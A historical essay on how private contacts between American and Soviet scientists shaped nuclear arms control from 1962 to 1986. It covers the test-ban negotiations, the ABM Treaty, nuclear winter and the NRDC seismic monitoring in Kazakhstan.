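In September 1962, at the tenth Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed to improve detection stations without staffing them with foreigners, by placing sealed automatic recorders, soon known as black boxes, on each state's territory. An international authority would check the recorders periodically and analyse their records. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1962), the scientists wanted enough data for the control commission to need "very few on-site inspections".

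An American panel had recommended unmanned stations in 1959, and US negotiators had already suggested them as a supplement to staffed posts. The Soviet government was refusing all inspections at the time of the London conference, but three of its scientists had now signed a statement that allowed for a few.

Such a proposal could have reached the two governments through scientists at these meetings, but this one is harder to trace. Penney and the Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko, who had both taken part in the official talks, had attended a smaller Pugwash meeting in Cambridge the week before. In *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, the American arms control specialist Brennan (1963) recorded how he passed ideas to Soviet guests in Cambridge and London. He sketched for Artsimovich a lock that would stop officers from using a nuclear weapon without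 a code from headquarters, then gave him the drawing, which Artsimovich put in his pocket. Brennan wrote the notes for a small readership at home, and they do not mention the black boxes.

In November the Soviet government proposed black boxes at the Geneva disarmament talks as a replacement for inspections. It later named three sites and said foreigners could help install the equipment. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said the West was "only too anxious" to use the boxes if they could bring a treaty nearer, according to a press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. But one of his ministers told Parliament in December that the boxes could not identify every event and that some inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

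An idea from a Pugwash meeting had become a Soviet negotiating position in about two months. But the Soviet scientists may not have persuaded their government. The government may have used them to try out a concession it was already considering.

### Two or three inspections

On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He said that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean remembered mentioning only eight to ten. Richards and Zavales also give that figure.

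Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser and a past Pugwash participant, may have added to the confusion when he discussed the deadlock with Fedorov that autumn. In the usual account, he suggested that Moscow offer three or four inspections so that Kennedy could lower his demand and the two could agree on a number in between. Fedorov, or somebody who read his report, seems to have mistaken this suggested opening bid for the final American offer.

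The evidence for this account is thin, and much of it comes from American recollections. Khrushchev also had a motive for claiming that the Americans had promised to accept his offer of three inspections, since the claim put pressure on Kennedy to honour it. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* pointed out at the time that the offer was not new, because Moscow had also made it between 1959 and 1961. But Khrushchev complained in private too. The American editor Norman Cousins, who visited him in April 1963, reported him as saying that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections because he believed this would secure a treaty, and that the Americans had then made him look foolish.

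If Khrushchev was sincere, the private talks had misled him about what his rival would accept. Informal talks are useful largely because an adviser who speaks only for himself can explore a compromise without committing his government. But Soviet officials, whose own scientists rarely spoke abroad without permission, were likely to take such remarks as an authorised offer. Dean was a diplomat, so the mistake was not limited to scientists. A written proposal through official channels would have prevented it, though perhaps neither government would have been willing to put such a low number on paper first.

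Officials then tried to bargain over the number of inspections and the number of automatic stations, known as black boxes. In January 1963 William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, discussed possible sites for the stations with Soviet diplomats. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* calls the number of inspections "the key item in the negotiations". The Americans wanted at least seven stations in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet side would accept only three. The talks ended on 31 January. The Americans later lowered their demand to seven inspections, but the Soviet side still offered only three.

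### Why the treaty left out underground tests

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not insist on a halt to underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty ten days later. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) called it the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War. The treaty provided for no inspections, control posts or black boxes, and each state would rely on its own instruments. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, tried to meet Soviet seismologists in Moscow, but his hosts said they were all away or unavailable.

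Kraft and Sachse report that Barth, in a later article, credited Pugwash with generating ideas that shaped policy, especially on the 1963 treaty. It is hard to credit Pugwash with the treaty's contents. The black boxes were meant for underground tests, which the treaty left out. In April 1959, Eisenhower had offered a ban limited to the atmosphere and the oceans. The final text was virtually identical to a draft the Western powers had proposed on 27 August 1962, days before the London conference. At most, the black boxes gave the governments something to negotiate about over the winter.

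Fallout explains the treaty's scope better, because the treaty banned the tests that spread it. In 1962 the nuclear powers tested more weapons than in any other year, and several scientists warned that radioactive iodine had reached dangerous levels and that milk might need to be protected. Scientists mattered here mainly by alarming the public in their own countries, which did not require them to agree with scientists on the other side.

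The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helps explain the timing of the treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the Western draft before the crisis and accepted nearly the same terms nine months after it. Richards and Zavales argue that the crisis made both governments more willing to compromise. They still disagreed over inspections, but a partial ban let them reach an agreement without resolving that dispute.

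The treaty banned tests in the environments where the experts had agreed in 1958 and left out underground tests, on which they had disagreed. Factors other than the scientists' agreement could also explain this scope. Tests in the air were easy to detect from outside, so neither government had to trust the other's experts. The American military also wanted to keep testing underground, and its leaders made an extensive underground programme a condition of their support. The governments did not extend the ban when detection improved. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could meet the standard that Washington had set in 1963. Yet the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades, and negotiators did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996. The doubts about detection were real in 1963, but they also gave opponents of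 a wider ban a respectable reason to refuse it.

Pugwash returned to the subject in September 1963, when a working group at its conference in Dubrovnik urged the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain to begin a joint seismological programme and exchange all their records. American scientists first set up seismic stations near a Soviet test site in 1986, under a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

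## 1960 to 1972: missile defence and the ABM Treaty

The test ban talks left scientists divided along national lines over how to interpret seismograph readings. Leading American and Soviet scientists also disagreed at first about missile defence, but by the late 1960s several of them had come to much the same view. In May 1972 their governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each promised not to defend its whole territory against the other's nuclear missiles. A fairly small group of Americans had worked out the argument for this counterintuitive promise. Scholars still dispute whether Soviet leaders signed because scientists had persuaded them or for reasons of their own.

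### Why a defence might leave both sides less safe

An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. Suppose a state has 500 warheads aimed at a rival whose defence stops 60% of them, so 200 get through. The state believes 500 must get through to deter the rival from attacking. If the defence still stops 60% of a larger attack, the state needs 1,250 warheads, since 40% of 1,250 is 500, so it builds 750 more.

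The defender can improve its system in response, but to let only 200 warheads through again, it must stop 1,050 of the 1,250, up from 300. That takes 750 more interceptions, one for each new warhead. If a warhead costs less than an interception, the attacker can cancel each improvement for less than the defender spent on it.

American arms controllers thought that the costs favoured the attacker. If each interceptor hits its target 60% of the time, 750 interceptions take about 1,250 interceptors. An attacker can put several warheads on one missile, or release decoys that radar cannot tell from warheads. It can also overwhelm a defence that has a fixed stock of interceptors. If the defence can make at most 300 interceptions, the attacker needs only 300 extra warheads to get 500 through.

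Even a missile defence that hardly worked could make a war worse. Nobody can test one against a real attack, so the attacker has to guess how well it will perform, and a cautious planner will guess high. Suppose a planner wants 500 warheads to get through and expects the defence to stop 60%, so he builds 1,250. If the defence stops only 20%, 1,000 get through, twice as many as if the rival had never built it.

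Defences could also tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. Suppose a surprise attack destroys 400 of a rival's 500 warheads on the ground. The rival fires back the remaining 100, and a defence that stops 60% lets 40 through. If the rival had fired all 500 first, 200 would have got through. A leader who expects war may decide that his country could survive 40. The rival's leader can make the same calculation, and so has a reason to strike first.

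A critic could reject the argument's assumption that the attacker will pay whatever it costs to maintain a fixed level of damage, and cheaper interceptors would reverse its comparison of costs. Its conclusion also went against common sense. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who explained that most American generals found such theories odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces, or defend its own cities even if it one day could.

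### How the argument became American policy

According to Adler, a national group of American experts worked out the argument, and the American government chose it from among competing ideas about nuclear weapons as the basis for negotiating with Moscow. It then spread to the Soviet Union, and the treaty made it a rule for both sides. On this account, Soviet scientists had no part in inventing the view that the two sides came to share.

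The American experts disagreed about why states arm. Some held that nations arm because their interests clash, while others believed that the weapons themselves cause much of the tension. They could work together because both camps favoured the same short-term measures. In 1960 they set out their ideas in a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. An enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out, a first for a specialised work of its kind.

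Several American scientists had come to distrust defences against nuclear attack through working on them. Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, was staff director of the Gaither study, a government review of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war. The work convinced him that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union was ready to match the American effort. In 1964 he and the physicist Herbert York, who had directed research at the Pentagon, argued in an article that more weapons technology would not make the United States safer. Paul Nitze, an influential defence official, called the article "outrageous".

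Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, adopted much of the argument and said an "action-reaction phenomenon" drove the arms race. But the US government accepted it only in part, and for much of this period it asked the Soviet Union to give up missile defences while preparing to build its own. In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a light defence with fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. In 1969 President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used the same components mainly to protect missile silos.

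Scientists opposed the Safeguard programme in public hearings, and it survived in the Senate by a single vote. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke in public on such matters were against it. But Donald Brennan, who had handed a Soviet guest his sketch of a nuclear weapon lock in 1962, became one of the best-known advocates of missile defence.

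### Pugwash and the Doty group

The Americans first put their case against missile defence to Soviet scientists at length in 1964. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, which opened in late January, Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Ruina had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which worked on missile defence. According to von Hippel (1989) in *Arms Control Physics*, the Americans said in that year's talks that ABM systems would not work against a determined adversary and would stimulate a race between offence and defence. They proposed a treaty to limit such systems.

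Large conferences gave little time to win over sceptics. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that the scientists needed smaller meetings to have any political effect, and traces the idea of a joint American and Soviet study group to the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Brennan was one of the group's early organisers. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had served on the President's Science Advisory Committee, took over and led it until 1975, and it became known as the Doty group. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers, the Ford Foundation began funding the group in 1963. The foundation had earlier turned Pugwash down.

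The first joint meeting, held off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, covered anti-missile systems among other subjects. Evangelista gives great weight to such private meetings in *Unarmed Forces*, the fullest study of the scientists' influence on Soviet policy. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American case in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to the meetings in between. Accounts of his views differ, but this is the best evidence that a particular person changed his mind.

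After a follow-up meeting in Moscow in 1965, the Vietnam War made contact difficult. Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and leader of the group's Soviet side, tried to arrange talks on missiles in late 1966 but could not get clearance. In June 1967 he told the Americans he thought the talks were urgent, and in October he invited them to Moscow.

*Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) lists State Department and arms control agency officials who met the group on 5 December. Almost all the specialists on Russia there thought the most useful result of the visit would be to bring Moscow to the official talks Washington had already proposed. Two days later Doty (1967) sent Millionshchikov a summary of the group's concerns, a list of questions and an article by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, whose sense of urgency the group shared.

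### Three days in Moscow

The two sides met from 28 to 30 December 1967. Besides Doty, Wiesner and Ruina, the Americans brought George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, Franklin Long, a chemist and presidential adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. The Soviet side included ten participants and a row of observers who sat silently at the back. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists their posts, some of which were very senior.

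| Soviet participant or observer | Post at the time |
|---|---|
| Mikhail Millionshchikov | Vice-president of the Academy of Sciences and chairman of the Soviet Pugwash committee |
| Lev Artsimovich | Physicist and member of the academy's governing presidium |
| Alexander Shchukin | Lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised arms development |
| Georgi Arbatov | Director of the academy's institute for the study of the United States |
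| Anatoly Gryzlov (observer) | Colonel general on the General Staff, responsible for arms control |
| Sergei Sokolov (observer) | First deputy defence minister |
| Stepan Korneev (observer) | KGB colonel at the academy |

The Americans had proposed discussing the technologies that were upsetting the strategic balance, and whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on missile defences. The Soviet hosts substituted their own agenda, which included "ways of reducing anti-ballistic missile systems and keeping them thin". The academicians were ready to discuss limits on a Soviet weapon in front of the General Staff, whatever their government thought at the time.

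According to *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' confidential record of the meeting, Doty opened by saying that each side assessed the other's plans conservatively and often overreacted, so that both became less secure as their weapons improved. Thin defences would not be dangerous in themselves, he said, but neither side could be sure that the other's would stay thin. Ruina explained that the planned American system could handle only a few objects and would be no use against the Soviet Union. He added that Soviet statements in favour of ABM had made it hard for its American opponents to argue that the United States should hold back while Moscow went ahead.

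Shchukin, who had the most direct part in Soviet weapons development of anyone at the table, was the one who openly resisted a central piece of the American case. He asked whether the Americans were saying that missile defence had led them to put several warheads on each missile, and said that if so he disagreed. Rathjens answered that the new American missiles with multiple warheads were the response to Soviet ABM, though perhaps an overreaction. He then asked whether Soviet mobile missiles were a reaction to the American defence.

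Wiesner said that a missile defence would be extremely unsettling if both sides cut their missiles to a "minimum deterrent", because it might stop most of a small retaliation. He had once put that minimum at one or two hundred rockets for each side. If both sides gave up offensive missiles altogether, a defence might be welcome as insurance against a few hidden ones.

The exchange went both ways. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Soviet Foreign Ministry, was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offence and defence together. He said this was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur in 1964, and pointed out that Soviet proposals had always linked the two. Wiesner agreed that both sides were now discussing them together. Millionshchikov called this a definite advance and thought the Americans had moved towards the Soviet position, at least on what a treaty should cover.

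The participants spent the second day on the Vietnam War. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had already called it a great gulf between the two sides. Millionshchikov said he personally could not imagine an arms agreement while the war threatened to cause a military confrontation, but the governments signed one while the war was still going on.

### What Soviet officials said, and when

The Soviet position shifted over about six years. For the later years the best evidence is what diplomats and leaders told the Americans.

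| Date | Soviet statement or action |
|---|---|
| October 1964 | General Nikolai Talensky defends missile defence in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* |
| November 1964 | The army parades an interceptor for a system around Moscow, which NATO calls Galosh |
| June 1967 | Alexei Kosygin, the premier, rejects limits on defences alone at the Glassboro summit |
| December 1967 | Soviet scientists put reducing ABM systems on the agenda of the Doty group |
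| June 1968 | Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, says Moscow is ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles |
| November 1969 | The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) open in Helsinki, and Soviet delegates accept that ABM systems could feed an arms race |
| 1970 | Moscow accepts an American offer to limit defences to the two capitals, and later proposes a treaty on ABM alone |
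| May 1971 | The two governments agree to concentrate on an ABM treaty, with some limits on offensive weapons |

Talensky regularly attended the Pugwash conferences, and he published his article after the Udaipur and Cambridge meetings. He argued that a defence threatens only attackers, and that a state which relies on deterrence alone depends on its enemy's goodwill. This was a reasonable position, and many Americans shared it. Arms controllers thought it was weak because it left out how the enemy would respond.

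Kosygin made much the same argument at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. McNamara told him that the United States would have to answer Soviet defences by expanding its offensive forces. According to McNamara's later account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. Kosygin also said that limits would have to cover offensive weapons, a point Khvostov pressed six months later.

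During the arms talks, the two governments swapped positions. By the end of 1970 Moscow wanted a treaty on defences alone, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. Nazarkin (2021) dates the compromise to May 1971, after a year and a half of negotiation. Any explanation of Soviet policy has to account for why Moscow accepted limits on defences and why it no longer wanted to tie them to limits on offensive missiles. A leader who had come to see defences as destabilising might want to limit them quickly, before the harder bargaining over offensive missiles, but so might a leader who was building offensive missiles fast and wanted to stop an American shield.

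### Testing the claim of influence

Some writers have no doubt that the scientists succeeded. Kubbig holds that, through Pugwash and the Doty group, the Americans radically changed the Soviet leadership's position on ABM. Von Hippel says that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped persuade their government. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a 1980s letter in which Soviet scientists recalled to American colleagues that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists that missile defences were both futile and counterproductive. The Soviet scientists wanted American help against a new missile defence programme, so they had a reason to emphasise an earlier success.

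To judge these claims, it helps to take in turn the five steps from agreement among scientists to a change of policy.

The evidence that scientists agreed is good for a few people and weak for the rest. Adler places the epistemic community in the United States and treats the meetings as one way its ideas spread, whereas Kubbig applies the term to the whole network. Shchukin's objection in December 1967 supports Adler's view, because it showed that the two sides did not yet share a central causal belief.

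It is also hard to show that the Soviet scientists needed the meetings. They could read the American debate in journals, and some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash turned against ABM after reading it. But Evangelista thinks these people were unusually independent-minded. The case in American articles was also based on American interests, and a Soviet physicist had more reason to listen to somebody he knew who told him, over several meetings, that limits would serve his own country too.

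Soviet participants had excellent access to the leadership, through personal or official links to Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, to Kosygin, and to members of the commission that oversaw arms control. Mstislav Keldysh, the academy's president, worked closely with Millionshchikov and had the leaders' respect. He spoke in favour of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces. At a conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist supported limits on ABM while a Soviet military official opposed them, and their quarrel came to the leaders' attention.

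Nobody has found a record of a scientist putting the argument to Brezhnev or Kosygin. The observers in Moscow could have reported every word, but reports by Gryzlov or Sokolov might have been hostile. Soviet secrecy explains some of the gap, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the complex structure of Pugwash makes it hard to research. We therefore can't infer much from the lack of a record.

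Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials. According to Nazarkin, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, raised the idea of renouncing ABM with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in January 1964, the month the Udaipur conference opened. McNamara made the case to Kosygin in person, and American negotiators continued to make it in Helsinki and Vienna. But Soviet leaders had less reason to suspect a trick when the warning came from their own academicians.

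The case for Pugwash's influence is weakest on whether Soviet leaders changed their minds. Soviet officials did say, in public and privately to the Americans, that defences could be destabilising. They may have believed it, or they may have learned that this was how to talk to Americans who wanted a treaty. During the 1960s the Soviet military was in any case moving from plans to strike first when war seemed imminent towards a force that could survive an attack and hit back. Some analysts date the beginning of the change to 1964 or 1965 and others to the end of 1966. The argument that defences tempt states to strike first makes more sense to a government that relies on retaliation than to one that plans to strike first itself. Much of this shift came from the armed forces, so it is hard to credit to Pugwash.

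The Americans learned of the new Soviet position mostly through official negotiations, and a treaty followed. Scientists' contacts in government had helped on the American side. Kissinger, who attended the Moscow meeting as a professor, became Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969 and conducted the decisive bargaining with Dobrynin.

### Other reasons to sign

The most damaging rival explanation is that the Moscow system performed poorly. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff wrote in May 1966 that a "very small number of missiles" with decoys could probably overwhelm it. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that the system was designed to deal with only six or seven incoming missiles. If Soviet engineers told Brezhnev the same, he gave up very little in 1972 and could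 have signed the treaty without believing that missile defences were destabilising.

Evangelista replies that optimism about the technology, however misguided, survived in Moscow. A government that still hopes to build a working defence needs a further reason to renounce one, and he thinks the scientists supplied it. The evidence on how much hope remained is unclear. The two explanations also partly overlap, because the American physicists had been telling their Soviet colleagues since 1964 that defences would not work. If a Soviet leader lost faith in the system because Artsimovich had explained the problem of decoys, that would also be influence, though about engineering more than war.

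A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much these doubts weaken the claim. Suppose Soviet leaders were equally likely to have given up on missile defence or to still have hopes for it. If they had given up, they would have signed without the scientists. If they still had hopes, suppose there was an even chance that American officials could have persuaded them without the scientists' help. The probability that the scientists made the difference is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. That would still be a large effect for a few meetings, but it is much smaller than Kubbig's confident language suggests.

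Cost gave both governments a motive to agree. Adler lists the hope of moving money to the civilian economy among the Soviet reasons for an agreement. But a government that only wants to save money can cancel its own programme without a treaty. Cost explains the treaty better if each side expected to have to match the other, because a mutual limit would then save money that restraint by one side would not.

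Soviet fear of American technology fits the timing well. The United States announced Sentinel in September 1967, and Moscow agreed to talks in 1968. The Americans had a strong lead in the relevant technology, and a treaty might stop them from using it. However, Millionshchikov was already pressing for discussions in June 1967, so the scientists' interest cannot have been a reaction to the announcement.

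The fear also involved only half of the American argument, that an enemy's shield makes one's own missiles less effective. Any general can see this, and the United States Strategic Air Command planned heavy nuclear strikes on Soviet ABM sites for that reason. The scientists' harder claim was that a state's own shield could endanger it by provoking the enemy to build more missiles or fire them sooner. The treaty does not show whether Soviet leaders accepted this claim, because it limited both countries' defences at once. However, they chose to keep the system around Moscow when the Americans offered a complete ban.

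Bargaining and the wish for better relations also played a part. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control success, and the Soviet Union wanted the United States to recognise it as an equal. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon's officials valued the treaty as a way to check, if not halt, the growth of Soviet strategic forces. Evangelista argues that none of these motives was decisive by itself. An arms control success could have taken several forms, and leaders with real faith in missile defence would probably have looked for one elsewhere. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but several causes could together have produced the decision without the scientists' advice.

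The scientists were most likely one of several causes of the treaty. They made the idea of limiting missile defences familiar and respectable in Moscow when leaders there already had other reasons to favour a limit. This could matter even if Brezhnev never accepted the whole American theory of deterrence. Scholars chose this case because a treaty followed, so it can show how a private network might affect policy, but not how often one does.

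### What the treaty limited

The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two countries cut this to one site each. The treaty forbade a defence of the whole country and banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each side would use its own satellites and other instruments to check the other's compliance. The treaty had no time limit, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice.

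The accompanying five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based and submarine launchers for long-range missiles. It left out bombers and did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so both governments could keep adding warheads without adding launchers. In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office expected critics to say that the treaty left the United States with a worthless missile defence and "a useless Washington defense", while doing nothing to reduce the offensive threat. It also expected them to point out that the Soviet Union would get some use from its Moscow system, against China, Britain or France.

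The critics had reason to complain about offensive weapons. Rathjens had told the Soviet scientists in 1967 that the United States was building missiles with several warheads because of Soviet ABM. After the treaty capped defences, the United States kept those missiles and the Soviet Union developed its own. The Soviet warhead stockpile continued to grow quickly after 1972. It might have grown even faster without the treaty, but neither side had been about to build a defence against a full attack by the other, so the treaty probably did little to reduce the pressure to add warheads. Armed forces also wanted more warheads for other reasons, including to cover more targets and to keep up with the rival.

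The ABM Treaty gave the American and Soviet governments a common public position from which to negotiate, that both would remain vulnerable to retaliation. Some American planners never accepted this and kept looking for an advantage, but later talks built on it. The treaty survived the dispute over Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

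## 1973 to 1991: Soviet scientists, nuclear winter and Gorbachev's policy

For about ten years after the ABM Treaty, private talks between American and Soviet scientists had little visible effect on arms policy. Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, the leading Soviet participants, both died in 1973, and Paul Doty stopped leading his study group two years later. Relations between the governments then broke down. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, the US Senate never ratified the second SALT treaty, and in January 1980 the Soviet government banished Andrei Sakharov, by then the country's best-known dissident, to the closed city of Gorky. Many American scientists cut off contact with Soviet colleagues in protest. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) joined a partial boycott mainly because of Sakharov, according to von Hippel, the Princeton physicist who chaired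 the FAS.

Rotblat thought that Pugwash had kept its influence in these years. *The impact of Pugwash* (Spencer, 1996) records his claim that the discussions influenced Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from November 1982 to February 1984 and was Mikhail Gorbachev's patron. Rotblat based this on later conversations with people such as Georgi Arbatov, who had attended the Moscow meeting of December 1967. This evidence is thin, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the official arms talks under Andropov. Rotblat also said that Andropov could listen, unlike Brezhnev before him or Chernenko after him, so by his account scientists had no receptive leader in Moscow for most of this period.

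Some contacts resumed before relations improved. A committee of the American National Academy of Sciences began meeting Soviet academicians in June 1981. Von Hippel credits these talks with helping to persuade Moscow to suspend its anti-satellite weapon tests in August 1983.

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan called for defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, which included work on space weapons, became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. The speech gave Soviet scientists a reason to organise, and that spring senior members of the Soviet Academy formed the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Its chairman, Evgeny Velikhov, had succeeded Artsimovich as head of the Soviet fusion programme and Millionshchikov as a vice-president of the academy. His deputies were Roald Sagdeev,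 director of the Space Research Institute, Andrei Kokoshin, a military analyst at Arbatov's institute, and Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist with his own television programme.

Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists, including himself, in arms control. He also wanted to reopen the debate of the 1960s with the roles reversed, so that the Soviet side would try to convince Washington, through American colleagues, that missile defences would backfire. The FAS accepted his invitation to Moscow in November 1983. Its delegates hoped that their hosts had influence but did not know whether they did. Von Hippel recalled in *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) that the delegates had never heard of Gorbachev. The Americans learned that Velikhov and Sagdeev were advising Gorbachev only after he became Soviet leader in March 1985.

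### Nuclear winter

In late 1983 American and Soviet scientists announced that a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Earth. Black smoke from burning cities would absorb sunlight high in the air, warming the upper air while the ground below grew cold and dark. Warm air above cold air suppresses the rising currents that make rain, so the smoke would take longer to wash out.

Leaders already knew that an attack would bring retaliation. If the new models were right, an attacker would ruin its own harvests even without retaliation. Few other scientific claims about nuclear weapons were so relevant to whether a country could hope to win by striking first.

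Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three American colleagues published the main calculation in *Science* in December 1983. For wars of several thousand megatons, their model gave land temperatures of −15°C to −25°C. They also found that about 100 megatons exploded over cities might bring months of frost, even in summer, because the cooling depended mostly on how much fuel burned. But the model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, without winds, seasons or oceans. The scientists acknowledged that heat from the oceans would make the cooling milder, especially near coasts.

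Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy's Computing Centre, used a three-dimensional model with oceans and winds, though on a very coarse grid and with the smoke fixed in place. They also found that temperatures would fall by tens of degrees in the continental interiors. Their result was not fully independent of the American one, because they had taken their smoke estimates from the Americans and Aleksandrov had learned climate modelling partly at an American research centre. If the smoke estimates were too high, both studies would have overestimated the cooling. Von Hippel wrote that Soviet computers were too limited for the Soviet studies to add much to the understanding of nuclear winter, and that the studies did more to make the concern international.

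Later models with moving smoke and warmer oceans gave lower estimates of the cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two American climate scientists, estimated that the northern middle latitudes would cool by an average of roughly 10 to 15 degrees in summer, mostly for weeks rather than months. They suggested "nuclear fall" as a better name, although cooling of this size in the growing season could still cause famine. In 2007 Stenchikov and two American colleagues calculated that sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. In their calculations, 150 million tonnes of smoke would lower the global average temperature by seven or eight degrees and keep it low for years. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise.

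Sagan argued from the theory that both sides should cut their arsenals below the level that could set off a nuclear winter, which he put at between several hundred and a couple of thousand warheads. In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the effect might be real, but treated it as another reason for existing policy, including missile defence. The long-range missile treaty that the two governments signed in 1991 still left each side with several thousand warheads, well above Sagan's threshold.

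In an interview published in 2000, Gorbachev said that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had shown how destructive a nuclear war would be to life on Earth, and that this knowledge had been a great stimulus to act. He was probably sincere, but he was speaking to a Western journalist some fifteen years after the events, and he did not name a decision that the models had changed. Soviet leaders had dreaded nuclear war since the 1950s. The evidence shows at most that nuclear winter deepened a fear he already had.

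### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He promised to extend the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States joined it. Reagan's officials declined because they wanted to test both warheads for new missiles and an anti-missile laser powered by a nuclear explosion. They said that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, that nobody could verify a halt, and that Moscow might be cheating with small explosions at its main test site in Kazakhstan.

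That autumn von Hippel met Velikhov in Copenhagen, at a conference for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth. Velikhov suggested that a credible outside group might come to the Soviet Union and check. Early in 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, wrote to both leaders with a similar proposal, which the Soviet foreign ministry found unacceptable. Jeremy Stone of the FAS then advised Cochran to try the Soviet Academy, and a delegation led by Sagdeev received the idea well at a meeting in Virginia in March.

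In April von Hippel went to Moscow with a group of parliamentarians who were urging the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to prolong the moratorium. The meeting consisted of polite statements over tea and biscuits. Von Hippel then took the group to see Velikhov, who asked at once whether they had any good ideas. The two physicists agreed to hold a workshop the following month.

Three Western groups came to the workshop, but the parliamentarians could monitor a testing halt only if both countries observed it, and the US Geological Survey needed the Reagan administration's support. That left the NRDC, which agreed with the academy to set up three stations around the main test site in each country and quickly raised $1 million from American foundations. By July a team of university seismologists was taking readings in Kazakhstan, 100 to 200 kilometres from the test site.

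The same month, von Hippel briefed Gorbachev in person. Opponents of a test ban had argued that a country could hide a banned test by setting it off during an earthquake. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording from Norway in which a distant earthquake hid a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan at low frequencies, but the explosion stood out at higher frequencies, where the earthquake's signal was much weaker. Gorbachev was reserved, but *Pravda* put the meeting on its front page the next day.

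The seismologists had started work before the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, considered whether to let them in. Many of its members disliked the idea of foreigners monitoring a Soviet test site when the United States had offered nothing in return. Von Hippel (2013) wrote that Gorbachev afterwards wondered aloud whether the project should go ahead, and that Velikhov replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" Six years later, von Hippel told Kurokawa that Gorbachev had suggested that they stop. Both versions come from Velikhov and reflect well on him. If the story is true, Velikhov had committed his government to a project that its leaders might have refused if he had asked first.

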